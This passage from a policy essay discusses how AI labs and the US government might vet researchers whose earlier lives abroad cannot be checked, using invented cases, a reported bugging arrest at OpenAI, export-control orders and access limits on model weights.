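IFP's proposals include a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The Defense Department would find and recruit the world's best AI researchers, possibly including people at Chinese laboratories whom it wanted for defense work. Recruits from those laboratories could be very valuable, but they would be among the hardest applicants to investigate, because they would have spent their most recent years in places where an American investigator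 could hardly ask questions without alerting the Chinese government.

If the new investigative standards cover five years for most checks, as the new questionnaire suggests they may, faster citizenship will make even more of a difference. Investigators would seldom need foreign sources for fixed-period checks on someone who naturalized in the usual way, because the five years required for citizenship would match the five years they had to cover. For Mateusz, on the faster route, they would still need foreign sources for three and a half years of most checks.

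Faster citizenship could also make foreign influence concerns harder to resolve, because a person who arrived eighteen months ago has had little time to form the American relationships that count in his favor. This would be true even if investigators had confirmed every year of his life in Warsaw.

Congress shouldn't expect faster naturalization to get researchers cleared quickly. That is not a strong argument against faster citizenship in general, because most AI researchers will never need a clearance, and new citizens who want one can apply later, when they have spent more of their recent lives in the United States.

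### An arrest after more than a decade in the United States

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who had lived in the United States longer than any of the fixed periods. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and obtained a green card. He had been in the country for more than a decade when OpenAI hired him in 2025, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, 2026).

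Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the criminal complaint, staff found the recorder on September 30 in a USB port on the back of a television. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. The complaint alleges that cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

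Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI fired him but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data.

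The case is useful for judging how much an agency can learn from someone's long residence. It doesn't test the clearance process, because Alfozan was a permanent resident and couldn't have applied for an ordinary clearance. If he had become a citizen and applied that October, his file would probably have looked much like Elif's. MIT could have confirmed his degree, and his jobs, homes and police records for the required years would have been in the United States, unless he had spent long periods elsewhere.

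Investigators would also have had witnesses. Three long-term friends later agreed to guarantee half of his $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Since they were willing to risk that much money for him, they would presumably have given him good references.

Prosecutors relied on Alfozan's current ties to Saudi Arabia in arguing to keep him in jail. They alleged in a detention memo that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The royal repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Investigators said they also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks"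 that included getting a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, three days after his arrest.

Alfozan's other ties were public. He was a part-time partner in a venture capital fund for the Middle East, and on a podcast in September he described a group of Saudi technology workers in Silicon Valley who advised organizations in the kingdom, including its social insurance agency. A background investigator would have had good reason to ask about both ties under the guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities, and the answers would have been the same whether he had arrived in 2015 or 2023.

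All of these facts could have innocent explanations. Alfozan was about to take parental leave, which many immigrants spend with relatives in their home countries, and plenty of people talk to a recruiter while they wait for their stock. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept him in jail as a flight risk and objected when the Saudi consulate offered to pay any bond the court set. On November 24, Tse ordered Alfozan's release with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

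Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays both statements from court filings that CNBC quoted.

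A single case can't show how often long-term residents betray their employers, even if the jury convicts the defendant, and an acquittal would make it weaker evidence still. But the court's questions about his relationship with the Saudi government were reasonable, and living in the United States for more than ten years did not resolve them. The Defense Department's 1987 rule would have let a naturalized citizen with ten years of residence be considered for a clearance in the ordinary way.

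After the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens. A company that followed their advice strictly would have turned Elif away in August 2026 but could have hired her in late September, once she was a citizen, although her past and her relatives in Ankara were the same in both months.

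## Ways to vet AI researchers whose earlier lives cannot be checked

Most jobs at American AI companies don't require a security clearance. The weights of an unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, but they are normally a company's trade secret, not classified information. The company therefore decides who may handle them and how thoroughly to vet those people first.

Export law restricts this choice for some foreign employees. A company may need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to share controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States, because the government treats this as an export to the person's own country (a "deemed export"). According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the rules do not apply to naturalized citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. The FAQs are more than ten years old, but the current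 statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, excludes the same groups from its definition of a "foreign person".

These rules depend on a person's present status and employer, and hardly at all on their past. Someone who grew up in India and later became British generally counts as British. In another example from the FAQs, an American company may hire an Indian citizen who once worked for an organization on the Entity List, a US list of restricted organizations. The company needs a license only for technology that would need one for India. If he is on sabbatical from that organization, the company also needs a license for technology it could otherwise share freely with Indians.

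### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5. It also gave a few cyberdefense partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

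Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic described the order as a restriction on "foreign nationals", but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations' definition leaves out lawful residents as well as citizens. If Elif, the invented researcher from Ankara, had been working at Anthropic that June, the letter would not have treated her as a foreign person. She was still three months away from citizenship, but she had held a green card since 2021. A colleague with the same history but a work visa instead of a green card would have needed a license. Hannah, a citizen from birth, could have been affected if she had still been working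 in London, because the letter also covered exports to any other country.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The rules then allowed these employees to use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not the other model. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In its account, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it mentioned no change in how it vets its staff.

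The government may not have had the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The objection is much weaker for employees who handle the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, whereas someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. A future order limited to foreign employees with access to weights would have a better chance in court, but it still wouldn't apply to a citizen who had arrived from abroad two years earlier.

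### Excluding people by nationality or origin

The Information reported, according to Just Security, that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in early June.

A ban has some advantages. A company knows its employees' citizenship, so it could apply the rule in a day, and the rule would work even on a skilled liar. Foreign governments can also put pressure on their citizens, especially those with families at home. *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reports that advocacy groups consider trade secrets at companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia vulnerable because the federal government does not oversee who works there. The Pentagon has raised a similar concern in court about Anthropic's many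 foreign employees, including some from China, according to Axios' *Pentagon: Anthropic's foreign workforce poses security risks*.

These groups are right that the government leaves most of this to companies, and October's arrest at OpenAI made their concern more pressing. But weak oversight is a reason to vet everyone with sensitive access better, and it doesn't justify excluding people by nationality.

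Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, argue that presuming every foreigner is a risk would give away an American advantage. They cite a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is also recruiting through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no previous ties to the country. Dwoskin and colleagues note that President Trump gave national medals to six technology leaders in October 2026, five of whom were immigrants. However, the example of famous founders is weak evidence about ordinary research engineers.

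Nobody knows how many researchers would leave if companies became more suspicious of them. Critics of a complete ban hardly need an estimate, since the ban would itself take foreign researchers off the most advanced work. An estimate matters more for judging milder measures, such as extra interviews for anyone born in China. More Chinese researchers seem to be staying in China, but higher pay and better laboratories there could explain much of that.

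A ban on foreign nationals would also be a very poor way to deal with pasts that nobody can check. It would let Mateusz, the invented researcher from Warsaw who became a citizen in November 2026, work on anything, although his university might never confirm his doctorate. It would exclude a Polish citizen who came to Chicago at 15 and is now finishing a doctorate there on a student visa, even though an investigator could confirm nearly all of her adult life by phone.

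The rule would have to go by where people come from to exclude Mateusz. Such a government rule would face the strict scrutiny that the court applied in *Huynh v. Carlucci*, and federal law generally forbids private employers to discriminate by national origin. The rule would still miss Hannah, whose recent years in London have left the largest gap.

### Full federal clearances

The government could require researchers with the most sensitive access to go through the same investigation as people who see Top Secret documents. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat AI labs' security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions.

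The economic argument for this is strong. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI. If a foreign government hides a flaw in a model to exploit in a war, the company loses no profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security can also fall behind rivals that don't. Likewise, a lab that takes six months to vet a researcher may lose her to one that takes a week.

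Federal investigators can also search FBI and CIA files and ask embassies for help, which a company can't do. Contractors' employees who contest a refusal can get written allegations and a hearing, which is more than most rejected job applicants get. At the 2024 rate of $4,435 for a Tier 5 investigation, checking 1,000 employees would cost about $4.4 million, a small sum for a leading lab.

Time and citizenship are much bigger obstacles. Contractors' employees wait eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) looks at how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. It lists clearances among the main barriers because they are slow and the work will often require ones that only US citizens can get. Requiring clearances at the labs would in effect ban foreign nationals from the jobs covered, including permanent residents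 whom the June letter did not affect.

The law also limits clearances to jobs that involve classified information, so the government would have to classify the weights, or Congress would have to create a new kind of authorization. Congress did something similar in 1946 for information about nuclear weapons.

Federal investigators couldn't make Mateusz's university reply either. But they would have more ways to ask than a company has, and they might find someone from Warsaw who now lives in the United States. If they failed, the agency would probably need a deviation to clear him, and it could refuse.

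### Government help with company vetting

A less drastic idea is for the government to help companies vet people but let the companies make the decisions. This has been official policy, at least on paper, since June 5, 2026, when President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually known as Memorandum 11.

The memorandum gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting". Help with vetting is therefore optional for both the officials and the companies. The memorandum doesn't specify which employees officials would check or what they would look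 for.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and no agency appears to have announced help with vetting since then. Officials could be helping quietly, since neither they nor the companies have much reason to advertise it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. But there is no public rule on whether the government will check a researcher's name, or against what.

The government had also sent companies conflicting messages. In April, senators asked AI companies what government support would help them protect their technology from China, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that export controls soon became a large part of the debate, though neither Memorandum 11 nor the June executive order mentioned them. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter a week after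 the president promised cooperation.

The best reason for government help is that the government has information a company could never obtain. Suppose an applicant spent three years at an institute in Novosibirsk, and the CIA knows that one of her supervisors there recruited students for Russian intelligence. An official with access to the right file might find this in an afternoon, and could then recommend that the company ask her about the supervisor or deny her access to the model weights.

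Of all the ways to improve company vetting, this is the most likely to reveal something new about an applicant's distant past. It works only if an intelligence agency had reason to take notice of the applicant at the time. A company might also wrongly treat an empty result as proof that officials had checked the applicant's past and found it clean.

Secrecy could also hurt innocent people. If an official tells a company only that it shouldn't give Elif access, she can't explain that he has confused her with another woman of the same name. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether officials advised against people born in Wuhan more often than the evidence justified, which is already a problem with the government's research-security checks. Officials should at least let the employee respond to any allegation they can safely disclose.

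Some companies may also be reluctant to ask. Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon and other departments to offer partnerships, but the Pentagon has cited Anthropic's foreign workforce against the company in a lawsuit. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to send the Pentagon a list of foreign-born employees.

### Company vetting scaled to access

Khawam and Schnabel propose that AI companies adapt the technology control plan, written procedures that defense contractors and chip makers have used for decades. The plan sets out who may have access to controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

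Under the proposal, an AI company would vet employees more thoroughly the more harm their access could do. For most, it would check only their legal status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there, and business or financial ties. For the few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards, the company would use a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and factors from the government's adjudicative guidelines.

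The paper is mainly about foreign employees and the risk of breaking export law. Under a plan limited to those concerns, Elif's company would have examined her ties to Turkey closely while she had a work visa, but could have stopped the day her green card arrived, even though her parents still lived in Ankara and her access was the same. Scaling vetting to access is a good principle, but companies should apply it to citizens too, including those born in the United States.

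Companies already do some of this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and that at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting and monitors insider risk. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. This hiring shows that Anthropic is putting in more effort, but the labs publish very little that would let anyone judge how well their vetting works.

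Constantin also quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warns that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there and will probably keep trying. Naturalized citizens are fairly well protected from this suspicion. The immigration authorities have had Mateusz's fingerprints and photograph since before he arrived, so an impostor would struggle to take over his identity now, though he could still have used false papers from the start.

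Companies can't search police files as easily as the government can, but they may have an easier time finding people who knew a researcher abroad. AI research is a fairly small field, so a lab considering Mateusz may already employ two people who studied or published with him in Warsaw. A manager can also phone his old supervisor without asking the Polish government for permission. These people may be his friends, so the company should question them separately.

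The proposal's greatest strength is that its burden falls mainly on a small number of employees. But although questions about travel and contacts would reveal that an applicant phones a cousin in Minsk every week, they would not reveal what he did there in 2017. To find that out, a company also has to look for witnesses.

The plan also can't replace export licenses for foreign employees who need controlled technology. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions let companies share technology with nationals of partner countries, but none applies to Chinese nationals. Technology with military uses comes under stricter rules, and the government's policy is to deny those licenses for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping such employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information while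 letting them use advanced models for other work.

### California's disclosure law

Most leading AI labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that orders a background report from an outside investigator must tell the job applicant in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the report.

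Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He argued that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it is about. For example, an assessment might reveal that a Shanghai investment fund is a front for Chinese intelligence, and it would help an actual agent to learn that American investigators knew this.

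Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. The government could keep the sensitive information under Memorandum 11 and give the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the California law and similar state laws only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The second remedy might achieve less than intended, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also generally requires employers to give applicants a copy of an outside background report before rejecting them based on it.

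The right to see the report is especially valuable to people who have lived abroad. Investigators can easily confuse two researchers called Wei Zhang, misspell a name from another alphabet, or assume that someone still belongs to a laboratory she left in 2016. The applicant can often correct such a mistake in five minutes. Any exemption should therefore cover the investigator's analysis and secret sources but not basic facts about the applicant's life, such as her past jobs.

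### Whether monitoring can replace a missing history

Companies could also focus less on applicants' pasts and more on what employees do after they are hired. Continuous vetting can detect a new arrest or sudden debts, and access limits can stop a person from taking model weights. A company can use logs to see who used which model and for what. Khawam and Schnabel recommend recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because these models can produce sensitive information that was never in any stored file.

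A company investigates people's pasts to predict whether they will steal or leak something, but it can guard against theft more directly by making it difficult. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the company's network lets no single employee send out more than one gigabyte a day. One employee would need 1,000 days to copy out the whole model. The limit works equally well against an agent recruited in Warsaw at 20 and a man from Ohio who decides to sell secrets at 45, even though an investigation of the second man's youth would have found nothing.

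Monitoring also creates evidence that people from abroad often lack. After three years at a lab, Mateusz has American supervisors and colleagues who have seen how he handles confidential work. If he later applies for a clearance, investigators can interview them.

But monitoring is much less useful against someone who was recruited long ago and has been inactive since. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in every 1,000 employees is a secret agent. If each agent had a 10 percent chance every year of doing something that monitoring would catch, 59 percent of them would still be undetected after five years. The chance that an employee with five clean years was an agent would then be about 1 in 1,700. If the agents were instructed to do nothing until they could reach the weights, five clean years would be no evidence of loyalty, and the chance would still be 1 in 1,000.

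The agent's first suspicious act could then be the theft itself. For some jobs this is acceptable, because the company can dismiss the person and limit the damage. But a foreign government that has a copy of a model's weights can keep it forever. If the company finds the theft in its logs the next morning, the police can use that evidence, but the company can do little about the loss. Access limits matter more here than logging or continuous vetting, because they can stop the first attempt.

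Access limits are only as effective as the company's security. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that outside assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. RAND designed Level 3 to withstand insiders as well as criminal gangs, so these ratings seriously weaken the case for relying on access limits. Nevo adds that the leading companies' public commitments include no plans to secure their systems robustly.

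Company monitoring also misses a lot. Private employers can't search many of the databases that the government uses for continuous vetting, and limits on file transfers can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea and describing it to someone. The recorder in October's case was allegedly meant to capture conversations, and logs of model use would not have helped find it.

So monitoring can replace some of the missing history in jobs where a single theft wouldn't be a disaster. In jobs where it would be, a company should try to fill in that history and also design the job so that one bad choice can't cause the loss.

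### Two jobs for Mateusz

Suppose an AI company is considering Mateusz for two jobs in December 2026. In the first, he would test how well models already on sale answer medical questions. In the second, he would maintain the servers that hold an unreleased model, and he could copy its weights. His university hasn't replied, and nobody has confirmed anything about his life before he came to the United States in June 2021. Neither job requires a deemed-export license, because he is a citizen.

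The company should treat the jobs differently, for reasons that can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would misuse his access, and that a careful inquiry into his years in Warsaw would cost $20,000 and halve that risk. If he could cause a loss of at most $1 million in the first job, the inquiry would reduce the expected loss from $1,000 to $500. If he could cause a loss of $10 billion in the second, it would reduce the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million.

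| | Testing released models | Maintaining servers with unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and restricted lists | Check both | Check both |
| Doctorate | Accept papers and a co-author's word | Also interview his supervisor |
| Life in Warsaw | No further inquiry | Find two or three people who knew him, including some he didn't name |
| Present ties to other countries | Ask about outside jobs that conflict with this one | Ask about relatives, money, travel and outside work |
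| Government files | Not needed | Request a check, if the government offers one |
| Limits on access | Ordinary office security | A second person approves any copying; the company reviews the logs |

For the first job, the company could finish vetting him in a few days. A slow registrar in Warsaw is not a good reason to turn him away, and the company can investigate further if he later asks to work with unreleased models.

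The second job takes several weeks of work. Mateusz has published papers, so the company can start with his co-authors who now live in the United States. It should also ask about his family in Poland. Poland is an American ally, so pressure from its government is unlikely, but the company should still ask about debts and anyone who has taken an unusual interest in his work.

If the company finds nobody who knew Mateusz in Warsaw, it can still hire him as long as he can't copy the model weights without a second person's approval. If 1 in 1,000 employees would steal the weights, and the company picks the second person at random, the chance that both would is about one in a million. The protection is much weaker if Mateusz can choose a friend who approves everything without looking, so the company has to assign the second person itself.

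Hannah should get the same treatment if she applies for the second job. The company knows no more about her years in London than it knows about Mateusz's time in Warsaw, and hers are more recent. It should ask her for the names of people who knew her there, and it shouldn't let her copy the weights alone until it has spoken to some of them.
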